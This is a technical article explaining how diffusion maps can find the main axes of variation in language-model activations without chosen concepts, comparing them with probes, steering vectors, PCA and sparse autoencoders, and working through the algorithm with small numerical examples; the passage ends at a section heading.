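# Diffusion maps of neural activations: finding a model's main axes of variation without choosing concepts first

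## Probes, chosen concepts and where selection enters

A diffusion map describes a large collection of data points with a few coordinates. The method, set out in *Diffusion maps* (Coifman and Lafon, 2006), links each point to its near neighbours, runs a random walk over the links, and uses the slowest-changing patterns of that walk as coordinates. It needs no labels, only the points and a rule for how similar two points are. When researchers apply it to a neural network, the points are activations, which are the vectors of numbers the network computes between input and output. Researchers hope that the leading coordinates will be the main ways in which the model's internal states vary, and that people can recognise what those are.

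In most research on the internals of language models, a researcher first picks a concept, such as truthfulness, then gathers examples with and without it and looks for the difference in the activations. This approach has produced many findings, but it involves more decisions than are usually apparent from the finished result, and using a diffusion map removes only some of them.

### Activations and the residual stream

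A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stack as a running sum. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the vector equals the token's embedding plus the output of every layer so far. This vector is called the residual stream. Each token has its own, and a component called attention copies information from one token's stream to another's, so the vector at the last word of a sentence can hold information about the first. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in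 a large one.

A twenty-token sentence in a fifty-layer model therefore produces a thousand residual-stream activations, and researchers have to choose which to collect. The individual entries of an activation vector mean little, because one could rotate the whole residual stream, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, without changing the model's behavior. So researchers look for meaning in directions and shapes.

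### How to make a probe and a steering vector

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a concept from activations. The researcher labels a set of inputs, runs the model on them, records the activation *h* for each at one layer and token position, and fits a weight vector *w* and a constant *b* so that the score

*s(h) = w · h + b*

comes out positive where the label says the concept is present and negative where it says the concept is absent. The vector *w* is then a candidate for the direction of that concept.

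A steering vector serves to change the model's behaviour. The commonest recipe is the difference of means, which *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) writes as

*v = mean of h over positive samples − mean of h over negative samples*,

with 50 samples of each kind. While the model generates text, the researcher adds *αv* to its activations, where *α* sets the strength. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises several variants: one subtracts a single pair of prompts, another averages over many pairs at the last token, and a third works on individual attention heads.

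Suppose an invented model has activations with only two entries. Two glowing film reviews produce (4, 1) and (6, 3), and two scathing ones produce (1, 1) and (1, 3). The means are (5, 2) and (1, 2), so the steering vector, which is their difference, is (4, 0). The probe *s* = first entry − 2.5 separates the two groups. A lukewarm review at (2, 0) scores −0.5, which puts it with the scathing ones. Adding half the steering vector moves it to (4, 0), which scores 1.5. One would have to run the model to find out whether it would then write more warmly.

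The second entry runs from 1 to 3 within both groups. Suppose it tracks review length. The probe gives it no weight, and the steering vector is zero in that entry, because nobody labelled the reviews by length.

### Directions, superposition and two methods without labels

Probes and steering vectors work best if a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a representation linear if each feature *i* has a direction *W<sub>i</sub>* and the activation when several features are present with strengths *x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, …* is *x<sub>1</sub>W<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>W<sub>2</sub> + …*. A feature can be an arbitrarily complicated function of the input, as long as the map from features to activation is linear. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks represent things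 this way.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version is false. Their counterexamples include the days of the week, which lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and numbers in addition problems, which lie on a spiral in several models. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, since a defender can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature in question. Lee, Canby and colleagues propose that anyone claiming a linear representation should name the model, the layer, the feature and the data.

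A probe's result can depend heavily on which labels the researcher chooses, as happened with a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell black stones from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy. On the same model and games, probes trained to tell "my" stones (those of the player to move) from "your" stones (the opponent's) reached 99%. A researcher who had tried only the first pair of labels could reasonably have concluded that the model had no linear representation of the board.

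A space with *d* dimensions has room for only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs many more features than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was active only rarely, the network kept more of them at overlapping angles, with some interference, which is called superposition. The toy networks show that superposition can happen, but the paper left open how far the details carry over to full-size models. Superposition matters for any method built on distances because every active feature contributes to the distance between two activations.

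Principal component analysis (PCA) is the oldest way to look for structure without labels. It subtracts the mean from the activations, computes their covariance matrix and takes the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The first is the straight direction along which the data vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to those before it. For the four film reviews, the first component lies about eight degrees from the first entry's axis and accounts for 83% of the variance. PCA would therefore have come close to the sentiment direction unaided, but a person would still have had to read the reviews to learn that it was sentiment. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that PCA cannot return more directions than the activation has dimensions, so it cannot list every feature in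 superposition. In *An Introduction to Diffusion Maps*, de la Porte, Herbst and colleagues (2008) contrast PCA's straight directions with diffusion maps, which are non-linear and are designed to find the curved surface on which the data lie.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is designed to address superposition. It is a separate two-layer network, much wider in the middle than the activation. The first layer, the encoder, turns an activation into a long list of non-negative strengths, most of them zero. The second, the decoder, multiplies each strength by a learned direction and adds up the results. The SAE is trained to rebuild the original activation accurately while using few non-zero strengths. The learned directions form a dictionary, and researchers try to interpret each entry from the inputs that activate it most. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) calls SAEs the predominant unsupervised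 way to decompose activations in language models, and notes their central assumption that one sparse dictionary of directions works for the whole space.

### What a probe cannot establish

Sharkey and colleagues point out that somebody has to define a concept well enough to build a labelled dataset before a probe can find it, so probing will not turn up a feature that nobody suspected. They note that even Contrast-Consistent Search, a related and partly unsupervised method that looks for an axis separating true from false propositions, needs data with clear positive and negative cases. Researchers who work with census data similarly object to choosing variables in advance.

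The other weakness is that a probe can find information in an activation that the later layers don't use. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on a model's final-layer residual stream recovered the right answer on 74% of the trials where the model had output a wrong one, 37 times the chance rate. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both this and the reverse in image models that count objects. Activations in the middle layers affected the answer although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, the count was easy to decode from the object tokens, but those tokens had no causal influence on the output.

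In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured how much a single probe overlaps with what the model relies on. The probe detects truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model that they instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used an SAE to split the activations into features, then ranked the features by how closely each lines up with the probe's direction and, separately, by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responds to it. Twelve features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing these shared features flipped the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing an equal number of features that only the probe relied on flipped the answer on 6%, and removing random features flipped it on 1%.

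The gap was smaller in a stricter check, where the experimenters ranked the features on half the data and removed them on the other half. The figures were then 12% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones, so the probe-only features do have some effect. But the shared features still had the larger figure across five random seeds, and the experimenters had to remove features to find this out, because inspecting the probe's weights would not have revealed it.

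Methods that don't use labels can share this weakness. Lee and colleagues distinguish the *formation* of a representation, tested by whether the feature can be decoded from the activation, from its *use*, tested by whether altering the feature changes the output as expected. A diffusion map is computed from recorded activations alone, so it provides evidence only about formation. An axis could be prominent, smooth and easy to name, yet irrelevant to anything the model does afterwards.

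### Where the researcher chooses

| Choice | Linear probe | Diffusion map |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Comes first | Plays no part in the computation |
| Labels | Every training example needs one | Come in only when someone checks the result |
| Prompts | Chosen to show the concept and its absence | Still chosen; they limit what can vary |
| Layer and token position | Chosen, usually by accuracy on held-out data | Still chosen, with no accuracy score as a guide |
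| Metric | Matters little | Decides which activations are neighbours |
| Scale | Hardly arises | The researcher sets how fast similarity fades with distance |
| Axis to report | The labels fix it | The researcher picks from many |
| Name of the axis | The label supplies it | The researcher supplies it afterwards |

In principle, then, a diffusion map removes the first two choices. The rest stay, and some get harder.

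The choice of prompts is the easiest kind of selection to overlook, and even a method that uses no labels can depend heavily on it. If every input is a film review, no axis for arithmetic will appear, whatever the method. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had one.

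Layer and token position are harder to choose for a diffusion map, because there are no held-out labels to compare the candidates against. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the standard practice for steering, which is to compute a candidate vector at each layer and position and then keep one. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) did much the same for probes, choosing by correlation with held-out labels. The best position was the marker that ends the user's turn for Gemma-3-27B and the last token before the reply for Qwen-3.5-122B. The choice made little difference there, since probes from the mid-to-late layers pointed in nearly the same direction wherever they were trained. Without labels, someone computing a diffusion map may be tempted to keep the layer whose picture looks best.

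A diffusion map depends on the choice of metric, which a plain linear probe largely avoids. In the example of the four film reviews, each review's nearest neighbour is at first the other review with the same verdict. If the second entry is multiplied by ten and the model's next layer divides it by ten again, the output doesn't change. The probe still works because it ignores the second entry, but each review's nearest neighbour is now the one with the same length and the opposite verdict. A diffusion map would therefore start from links between reviews of equal length instead of links between reviews that agree.

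Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, inserted an invertible linear transformation after a hidden layer in small trained image classifiers, cancelled it in the next set of weights, and compared each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after. The predictions did not change, but the average overlap between the two neighbour lists (neighbours in both lists, divided by neighbours in either) fell to 0.72, so about eight of the ten neighbours stayed the same. The size of the effect could be quite different in a language model. But the freedom to transform activations in this way follows from algebra, so the distance between two activations is partly a convention.

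With a diffusion map, a person still has to choose an axis and name it. A probe produces one direction for a concept chosen in advance, but a diffusion map produces a ranked series of axes, and the person then looks for a variable that each one might correspond to. With 20 axes and 50 candidate variables, there are 1,000 possible matches, and around 50 of them would pass the conventional 5% significance test by chance alone.

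### How a chosen concept can return without labels

A method presented as unsupervised can still depend on chosen concepts. In *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*, LeVi, David and Fomin (2026) share the motive behind diffusion maps. They object that many interpretability methods begin with labelled examples of a human-defined concept, which may reflect human biases. Their own method, which they present as unsupervised, runs the model on an input *p*, such as an object's name, and records the final-layer activation at the last token, *m(p)*. It then puts a fixed instruction *Q* before the same input, runs the model again and takes the difference, *m(Q‖p) − m(p)*. The chosen concept enters through *Q*. One instruction asks whether the object can be found in the desert, and another asks whether a prompt is malicious.

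The researchers write that *Q* "defines the reasoning feature of interest", so they are choosing a concept with a sentence instead of a labelled dataset. The inputs also reflect this choice, since 20 of the 80 objects are from the desert, 20 are from the ocean and 40 are neutral.

Labels come back too, although the model supplies them. Its yes-or-no answer to *Q* sorts the inputs into two classes, and the difference between the class means gives a direction. To test it, LeVi and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it on 12 neutral objects such as a piano. At a suitable strength, the class-mean direction flipped 11 or 12 of the 12 answers from "no" to "yes" for each of three concept instructions. They also tried the plain average of *m(Q‖p) − m(p)*, which involves no sorting by answer, and it flipped between none and two. The part of the method with no labels of any kind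 was the part that barely steered. (For the instruction about malicious prompts, even the class-mean direction flipped nothing.)

The experiment still seems to have captured what LeVi and colleagues wanted, which was the model's own judgement. When the model's verdict disagreed with the dataset's label, a classifier trained on the verdicts matched the model's verdict 69% of the time for Llama and 74% for Gemma. The method removes the need for human annotation, but people still choose the concept, as they do with any probe.

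The same paper also shows how selection can enter at the reporting stage. LeVi and colleagues used their activation differences to predict which extra dataset would most improve a classifier, trying eight ways of computing the difference, eight metrics, and combinations of these. The best combination of three picked the right dataset in 18 of the 19 trials (94.7%) where all the necessary quantities existed. Across all 50 trials, the best pair was right 62% of the time, against 17% for random guessing. As they acknowledge, they chose the best combinations on the same trials they used to score them, so the figures may be too high. The same criticism applies to anyone who computes dozens of diffusion coordinates and reports the one that matches something.

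A fair trial of diffusion maps should test whether the leading axes, computed without labels, match variables that people can name and that the model uses. To limit their own choices, researchers should fix the prompts, the layer, the metric and the number of axes that will count before anyone looks at what the axes resemble. They should compare the axes with variables that played no part in building the map, and check that any match holds on fresh inputs. They should then shift activations along an axis and see whether the output changes in the way the axis's name predicts, and by more than it does for a random shift of the same size.

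## How a diffusion map is computed

Many of the choices a fair trial would have to fix in advance are settings in the diffusion-map algorithm. The algorithm starts with *n* activations, *h<sub>1</sub>* to *h<sub>n</sub>*, usually all from the same layer.

### From activations to a random walk

First, compute the distance between every pair of activations. The usual choice is Euclidean distance, *d<sub>ij</sub>* = ‖*h<sub>i</sub>* − *h<sub>j</sub>*‖, though others are possible. Then turn each distance into a similarity with a Gaussian kernel:

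*K<sub>ij</sub>* = exp(−*d<sub>ij</sub>*² / *ε*).

The bandwidth *ε* sets how fast similarity falls with distance. With *ε* = 1, two activations have a similarity of 0.37 at distance 1, 0.018 at distance 2 and about 0.0001 at distance 3. In *Study of the Diffusion Map Method*, a master's thesis on social-science data, Beier (2025) warns that papers put different constants in the exponent, so a bandwidth from one paper may need converting before it is used in another paper's formula.

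The kernel deliberately discards nearly all information about long distances. If a picture of a numeral is rotated by a few degrees, it stays close to the original, pixel by pixel. If it is turned upside down, it is about as far from the original as a picture of a different numeral, so the distance is no longer informative. The hope is that chains of short distances will reveal the overall shape.

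Beier tested this with pictures of clock faces. Given 36 pictures at five-minute intervals from 3:00 to 5:55, the map put them in order of time. When the pictures came only from shortly after 2, 5, 7 and 10 o'clock, it produced four clusters in no sensible order, although it sorted the pictures within each cluster fairly well. Film reviews with one, three and five stars could likewise come out in the wrong order if there were no two-star and four-star reviews to link them.

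Many researchers also apply a nearest-neighbour cut-off, which keeps each activation's links to its *N* nearest neighbours and sets the other similarities to zero. This relation isn't always mutual, so they need a rule that keeps the matrix symmetric. Beier keeps a link only if each point is among the other's nearest neighbours, while a looser rule requires this of only one of the two points.

Coifman and Lafon then correct for how densely the data were sampled:

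*q<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>j</sub> *K<sub>ij</sub>*,

*K<sub>ij</sub><sup>(α)</sup>* = *K<sub>ij</sub>* / (*q<sub>i</sub><sup>α</sup>* *q<sub>j</sub><sup>α</sup>*).

The sum *q<sub>i</sub>* is large where activations are crowded, so it is a rough measure of density. With *α* = 0, the kernel is unchanged. With *α* = 1, a link between two points with *q* = 100 shrinks by a factor of 10,000, while a link between two points with *q* = 10 shrinks by a factor of 100. In the limit of many points, *α* = 1 removes the influence of density.

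*Emergent Spaces for Coupled Oscillators* (Thiem, Kooshkbaghi and colleagues, 2020) uses *α* = 1 throughout, but Beier leaves this step out after seeing no improvement from it.

The last step is to divide each row by its sum:

*r<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>j</sub> *K<sub>ij</sub><sup>(α)</sup>*,

*P<sub>ij</sub>* = *K<sub>ij</sub><sup>(α)</sup>* / *r<sub>i</sub>*.

Each row of *P* now adds up to 1, so *P<sub>ij</sub>* is the probability that a walker at activation *i* steps next to activation *j*. The entries of the matrix power *P<sup>t</sup>* are the probabilities of getting from one activation to another in *t* steps. The walk is a way of describing the data, not something the language model does.

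### From the walk to coordinates

Suppose each activation has a number. Multiplying the list of numbers by *P* replaces each one with the average of the numbers one step away. Differences between close neighbours disappear quickly under this averaging, while differences between poorly connected regions last. An eigenvector *ψ* is a list whose entries are all multiplied by the same factor *λ*, so *Pψ* = *λψ*. The constant list has *λ<sub>0</sub>* = 1 and doesn't distinguish between activations. The other eigenvectors, ranked by eigenvalue, give the coordinates.

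*P* is generally not symmetric. An activation on the edge of a crowd may depend heavily on one neighbour that hardly depends on it. The usual way round this is to compute the eigenvectors of a related symmetric matrix,

*A<sub>ij</sub>* = *K<sub>ij</sub><sup>(α)</sup>* / √(*r<sub>i</sub>* *r<sub>j</sub>*),

which has the same eigenvalues as *P*. Its eigenvectors *φ<sub>l</sub>* are at right angles to one another and can all have length 1. Dividing them by √*π<sub>i</sub>* gives the eigenvectors of *P*:

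*ψ<sub>l</sub>(i)* = *φ<sub>l</sub>(i)* / √*π<sub>i</sub>*, with *π<sub>i</sub>* = *r<sub>i</sub>* / Σ<sub>j</sub> *r<sub>j</sub>*.

Here *π<sub>i</sub>* is the long-run share of time the walker spends at activation *i*. García-Heredia, Alaíz and Fernández (2025), in *Deep Diffusion Maps*, point out that the length of *ψ<sub>l</sub>* is therefore not arbitrary. If a software library computes the eigenvectors of *P* directly, it will usually return them scaled to length 1, and distances in the resulting map will be wrong.

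The diffusion map gives activation *i* the coordinates

*Ψ<sub>t</sub>(i)* = (*λ<sub>1</sub><sup>t</sup>* *ψ<sub>1</sub>(i)*, *λ<sub>2</sub><sup>t</sup>* *ψ<sub>2</sub>(i)*, …, *λ<sub>k</sub><sup>t</sup>* *ψ<sub>k</sub>(i)*),

where the researcher chooses the number of steps *t* and the number of coordinates *k*. The sign of each coordinate is arbitrary, so two runs on the same data can produce mirror images.

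### Two triangles

In an example with six points, A, B and C form a triangle with links of weight 1, as do D, E and F. The only link between the triangles joins C to D and has weight 0.1. The row sums are 2.1 for C and D and 2 for the rest. A walker at A goes to B or C with equal probability, and a walker at C crosses to D with probability 0.1/2.1, or 4.8%.

The slowest pattern should contrast the triangles, so we can try the values 1, 1, *y*, −*y*, −1, −1 for A to F. Averaging at A requires (1 + *y*)/2 = *λ*, and averaging at C requires (2 − 0.1*y*)/2.1 = *λy*. Combining these gives 4.2*λ*² − 1.9*λ* − 2.1 = 0, whose positive root is *λ* = 0.969. This is the second-largest eigenvalue, after the trivial eigenvalue 1, and the other four lie between −0.45 and −0.52. With the correct scaling, the first diffusion coordinate (before any power of *λ*) is 1.02 for A and B, 0.96 for C, −0.96 for D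 and −1.02 for E and F. Its sign separates the triangles, and its values at C and D, the two points on the bridge, are slightly closer to zero.

The pattern loses about 3% of its size at each step. Its relaxation time, 1/(1 − *λ*), is a standard measure of how long it lasts and is about 32 steps here. A walker that starts at A has an 87% chance of being in its original triangle after 10 steps and a 68% chance after 32, and the chance approaches 50% in the long run.

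### Diffusion distance

The coordinates have a precise meaning in terms of the walk. Start one walker at *i* and another at *j*, let both take *t* steps, and compare where they are likely to be. If *p<sub>t</sub>(i, k)* is the probability of getting from *i* to *k* in *t* steps, the diffusion distance is

*D<sub>t</sub>(i, j)*² = Σ<sub>k</sub> [*p<sub>t</sub>(i, k)* − *p<sub>t</sub>(j, k)*]² / *π<sub>k</sub>*.

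The diffusion distance between two points is small when many short paths connect them. Coifman and Lafon argue that this distance is less sensitive to noise than the length of the shortest path, which one stray link can change a great deal, because it adds up all the paths.

Diffusion distance equals ordinary straight-line distance in the map, provided the map includes all *n* − 1 non-trivial coordinates. To see why, write the probabilities in terms of the eigenvectors:

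*p<sub>t</sub>(i, k)* = *π<sub>k</sub>* Σ<sub>l</sub> *λ<sub>l</sub><sup>t</sup>* *ψ<sub>l</sub>(i)* *ψ<sub>l</sub>(k)*.

Subtract the same expression for *j*, square the difference, divide by *π<sub>k</sub>* and sum over *k*:

*D<sub>t</sub>(i, j)*² = Σ<sub>k</sub> *π<sub>k</sub>* [Σ<sub>l</sub> *λ<sub>l</sub><sup>t</sup>* (*ψ<sub>l</sub>(i)* − *ψ<sub>l</sub>(j)*) *ψ<sub>l</sub>(k)*]².

Expanding the square produces sums of the form Σ<sub>k</sub> *π<sub>k</sub>* *ψ<sub>l</sub>(k)* *ψ<sub>m</sub>(k)*. Since the vectors *φ<sub>l</sub>* have length 1 and are at right angles, such a sum is 1 when *l* = *m* and 0 otherwise. The cross terms vanish, which leaves

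*D<sub>t</sub>(i, j)*² = Σ<sub>l≥1</sub> *λ<sub>l</sub><sup>2t</sup>* (*ψ<sub>l</sub>(i)* − *ψ<sub>l</sub>(j)*)².

This is the squared distance between *Ψ<sub>t</sub>(i)* and *Ψ<sub>t</sub>(j)*. The term for *l* = 0 is missing because *ψ<sub>0</sub>* is constant. Nadler, Lafon and colleagues emphasise in *Diffusion Maps, Spectral Clustering and Eigenfunctions of Fokker-Planck Operators* that the proof depends on dividing by *π<sub>k</sub>* in the definition.

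In the two triangles, A and B are 1.75 apart after one step, and A and F are 2.44 apart. After ten steps, these distances are 0.003 and 1.49. Walkers from A and B are then practically indistinguishable, and the first coordinate alone gives the distance from A to F almost exactly. After one step, it gives 1.98 instead of 2.44. Nadler and colleagues prove more generally that, for any *k*, the first *k* eigenvectors give the *k*-dimensional approximation to the walk's probabilities with the least average squared error.

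### A ring of twelve points

Now put 12 points in a ring and let the walker step to either neighbour with probability ½. Give point *j* the value cos(30° × *j*). The average of its two neighbours is

½ cos(30°(*j* − 1)) + ½ cos(30°(*j* + 1)) = cos 30° × cos(30° × *j*),

so this is an eigenvector with eigenvalue cos 30° = 0.866. The same calculation works with sines, so the eigenvalue occurs twice. Plotting the cosine values against the sine values puts the 12 points on a circle in their original order, although the algorithm received nothing but a list of links.

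Because the two eigenvalues are equal, any rotation of the pair of eigenvectors is an equally good answer. If the points stood for the months, one run might produce one axis from January to July and a second from April to October, while another run might tilt both axes. The circle is in the data, but neither axis means anything alone, so anyone who checks diffusion coordinates one at a time against a list of variables could miss the circle.

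The next pair has eigenvalue cos 60° = 0.5 and completes two cycles around the circle. It adds no new direction because it can be computed from the previous pair, for example by cos 2*θ* = 2cos²*θ* − 1. Thiem and colleagues test for such repeats by trying to predict each eigenvector from the earlier ones, with a separate linear fit around each data point. A scaled error near 0 marks a repeat, and an error near 1 suggests a new direction.

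This ring also has an eigenvalue of −1, because the walker always alternates between odd and even points, so the walk never settles. Coifman and Lafon avoid the problem by giving each point some similarity to itself, which is 1 in a Gaussian kernel. If the walker on the ring stays put a third of the time, the eigenvalue of −1 becomes −⅓ and the eigenvalue of 0.866 becomes 0.911, while the eigenvectors stay the same.

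### What "dominant" means

PCA ranks axes by variance, while a diffusion map ranks them by how slowly the walk mixes along them. The two rankings often agree, because a long, evenly filled direction has a large variance and takes the walk a long time to cross, but they disagree when there is a narrow gap in the data.

Suppose 20 points lie in two parallel rows of ten, with neighbours in a row 1 apart and the rows 3 apart. The variance is 8.25 along the rows and 2.25 across them, so the first PCA axis runs along the rows and accounts for 79% of the total. With *ε* = 1 and *α* = 0, a walker takes roughly 40 steps to spread along its row but about 4,000 to spread across both rows. The first diffusion coordinate therefore depends only on which row a point is in.

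Nadler and colleagues describe a similar case in which points are spread with uniform density through two large containers and the thin tube that joins them. The leading coordinate is nearly constant in each container and changes sharply in the tube, because a random walker moves throughout its own container long before it leaves.

In some fields, the slow axes of a diffusion map correspond to slow physical processes. *Local and global perspectives on diffusion maps* (Trstanova, Leimkuhler and Lelièvre, 2020) applies the method to simulated molecules, which jitter within one folded shape for a long time before they switch to another. The leading coordinates describe these rare switches, which chemists care about. A set of activations has no such physical timescale, so an axis that is slow to mix reflects only a weak connection in the sample. For example, five activations from an odd prompt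 can produce the leading axis if they are almost disconnected from ten thousand others.

### Choosing the bandwidth

The order of the coordinates depends on *ε*. If *ε* rises from 1 to 10 in the two-row example, the walker crosses between the rows easily. The eigenvalue for the contrast between rows falls from 0.9998 to 0.42, while the one for position along them is still around 0.7, so the first coordinate now runs along the rows, as in PCA.

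Beier found the same dependence on the Swiss roll, a standard test set in which the points lie on a sheet rolled up in three dimensions. With 2,000 points and every variable standardised, *ε* = 0.1 unrolled the sheet. At *ε* = 0.01 the links broke up, and at *ε* = 1 the walker took short cuts between the layers of the roll. At *ε* = 10,000 the result was identical to PCA. When *ε* is very large, exp(−*d*²/*ε*) is close to 1 − *d*²/*ε*, so the kernel depends almost entirely on squared distances, and classical multidimensional scaling, an older method that works from squared distances, gives the same result as PCA. Beier also traces one published claim, that diffusion maps cannot unroll the Swiss roll, to a bad choice of *ε*.

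Several rules of thumb exist for choosing the bandwidth. One is to use the average squared distance from each point to its nearest neighbour. On the Swiss roll this gave 0.015, which Beier had to adjust to get a useful result. Another is to add up all the similarities at each of a range of bandwidths, plot the totals on logarithmic axes, and choose a bandwidth from the stretch where the plot rises in a straight line. That stretch included values such as 0.2 and 1, which Beier judged unsuitable.

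Thiem and colleagues first set the kernel width to the median distance between pairs of points, then adjust it. With three standardised variables, the mean squared distance between two points is 6, so the starting kernel would be tens of times too wide for Beier's data.

Beier starts from the nearest-neighbour rule, raises *ε* while the links are broken, stops at a "meaningful result", and treats any resemblance to PCA as a sign that *ε* is too large. That is reasonable for a Swiss roll, where everyone knows what the answer looks like. Nobody knows this for activations, so a researcher who tunes *ε* until the axes look meaningful has reintroduced the selection that the method was meant to avoid.

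The other settings interact with the bandwidth. When Beier kept only the ten nearest neighbours, the map unrolled the Swiss roll even at *ε* = 1. According to *Spectral Connectivity Analysis* (2008), the bandwidth and the number of coordinates often interact in a complicated way. So it isn't safe to tune the settings one at a time. It is better to report the map over a range of bandwidths and trust only the axes that persist.

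Sometimes no single bandwidth will do. Nadler and colleagues show a set with one large cluster and two small ones. The first eigenvector separated the large cluster from the small pair. The second described variation inside the large cluster when it could have split the small ones. They suggest letting the bandwidth vary with location. A common version is

*K<sub>ij</sub>* = exp(−*d<sub>ij</sub>*² / (*σ<sub>i</sub>* *σ<sub>j</sub>*)),

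where *σ<sub>i</sub>* is the distance from point *i* to, say, its tenth nearest neighbour. Similarity then fades quickly in crowded regions and slowly in sparse ones. The researcher still has to choose a number, but it is now a number of neighbours, which is easier to carry over from one layer or model to another than a distance.

### How many steps and how many coordinates

Coifman and Lafon present *t* as a scale. They generated 900 points in three clusters and looked at the probabilities in *P<sup>t</sup>*. After 8 steps, the matrix had three distinct blocks. After 64, the two closest clusters had merged, and after 1,024, all three had.

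Beier disagrees about how much this matters. The eigenvectors of *P<sup>t</sup>* are the same as those of *P*, so changing *t* only multiplies each coordinate by a constant. The clusters seem to merge because the whole map shrinks, but they are still visible after zooming in. Beier therefore sets *t* = 1.

The diffusion time *t* affects distances across several coordinates, as used in clustering or nearest-neighbour search, because it determines how much each coordinate counts. It makes no difference to whether a single coordinate, such as the third, tracks sentiment, because rescaling an axis doesn't change its correlation with anything.

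Coifman and Lafon also use *t* to decide how many coordinates to keep. They keep those for which |*λ<sub>l</sub>*|*<sup>t</sup>* is greater than *δ*|*λ<sub>1</sub>*|*<sup>t</sup>*, where *δ* is the error they will accept. Suppose the first two eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.8 and *δ* is 0.1. At *t* = 1 the ratio is 0.89, so the second coordinate is kept. At *t* = 20 the ratio is 0.095, so it is dropped, although the data are the same. The rule controls how well the map reproduces diffusion distance at a given *t*. Beier objects that it doesn't show how many dimensions the data have, or whether the map is any good.

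### New activations and large collections

The algorithm gives coordinates only to the activations it started with. To check an axis on fresh inputs, a researcher needs to place new activations on the existing map. The standard tool is the Nyström extension. For the original points, *Pψ* = *λψ* means that each coordinate equals the average over its neighbours divided by *λ*. The extension applies the same formula to a new activation *h*:

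*ψ<sub>l</sub>(h)* ≈ (1/*λ<sub>l</sub>*) Σ<sub>i</sub> *p(h, h<sub>i</sub>)* *ψ<sub>l</sub>(i)*,

where *p(h, h<sub>i</sub>)* is the probability of stepping from *h* to the original activation *h<sub>i</sub>*. In the example of the triangles, a new point with equal links to A and B alone gets 1.02/0.969, or about 1.05. A new point with equal links to C and D gets 0. For coordinates with small eigenvalues the formula divides by a number near zero, so errors grow.

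The extension can't add an axis, and it gives no warning when a new activation is unlike anything in the original set. The probabilities still sum to 1, so the formula gives such an activation a coordinate based on the nearest original points, even if they are far away. Researchers should check the distance to the nearest original point before trusting the coordinate.

The other practical limit is memory and computing time. García-Heredia and colleagues note that memory grows with the square of the number of points and computing time with its cube. Five thousand sentences of 20 tokens give 100,000 activations at a single layer, so the full matrix has ten billion entries and takes up 80 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry. Keeping only 50 neighbours per point cuts that to about five million entries. Specialised routines can find the first few eigenvectors of such a matrix without computing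 the rest.

The Nyström extension also reduces computation, since one can build the map on a subset of *M* points and extend it to all *n*. Memory use then grows with *nM* and running time with *nM*². *Landmark Diffusion Maps (L-dMaps)* reports that new points were placed up to 50 times faster on data from molecular simulations, with errors under 4%.

García-Heredia and colleagues propose training a neural network to output the coordinates directly, which avoids the eigenvector calculation. Their training objective fixes the map only up to a rotation or reflection. These preserve distances but may mix the axes, which would make them harder to name. A small eigenvector calculation on the network's outputs can separate the axes again as long as the eigenvalues differ.

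### Related methods

Laplacian eigenmaps, an earlier method, finds coordinates *y* that keep strongly linked points together by minimizing Σ *K<sub>ij</sub>*(*y<sub>i</sub>* − *y<sub>j</sub>*)², with a constraint that stops all the points from collapsing into one. If both methods use the same kernel, their eigenvectors are the same, and an eigenvalue *λ* in the diffusion map corresponds to 1 − *λ* in Laplacian eigenmaps. Beier therefore calls the diffusion map a probabilistic interpretation of existing methods more than a new algorithm. The diffusion map adds a correction for density and the scaling by *λ<sup>t</sup>*, which gives distances in the map their meaning.

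PHATE, a visualisation method from biology, begins with the same kind of walk. It takes logarithms of the *t*-step probabilities, measures distances between them, and arranges the points in two or three dimensions to match those distances. UMAP, probably the most familiar of these methods, also builds a graph of nearest neighbours, with a separate distance scale for each point. It then moves the points in the plane, pulling linked ones together and pushing others apart. Both methods are good for making pictures, but UMAP's horizontal and vertical directions have no ranking and no separate meaning, so unlike diffusion coordinates, they aren't candidates for a model's main axes of variation.

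Diffusion geometry, which Jones and Lanners (2026), in *Computing Diffusion Geometry*, develop into a set of computational tools, uses the walk for something else. It starts from the same row-normalised matrix *P*, but computes local quantities. For two functions *f* and *g* on the data, the basic one is

*Γ<sub>i</sub>(f, g)* = (1/2*t*) Σ<sub>j</sub> *P<sub>ij</sub>* (*f<sub>j</sub>* − *f<sub>i</sub>*)(*g<sub>j</sub>* − *g<sub>i</sub>*),

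where *t* is now the kernel's time scale. It measures whether *f* and *g* rise together around point *i*, and from it Jones and Lanners build gradients, curvature and other tools of calculus. They don't assume that the data form a manifold. Their examples include shapes that branch, and shapes that are a line in one place and a surface in another, which they argue is what most real data look like.

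## Theory: sampling density, sample size and the order of the axes

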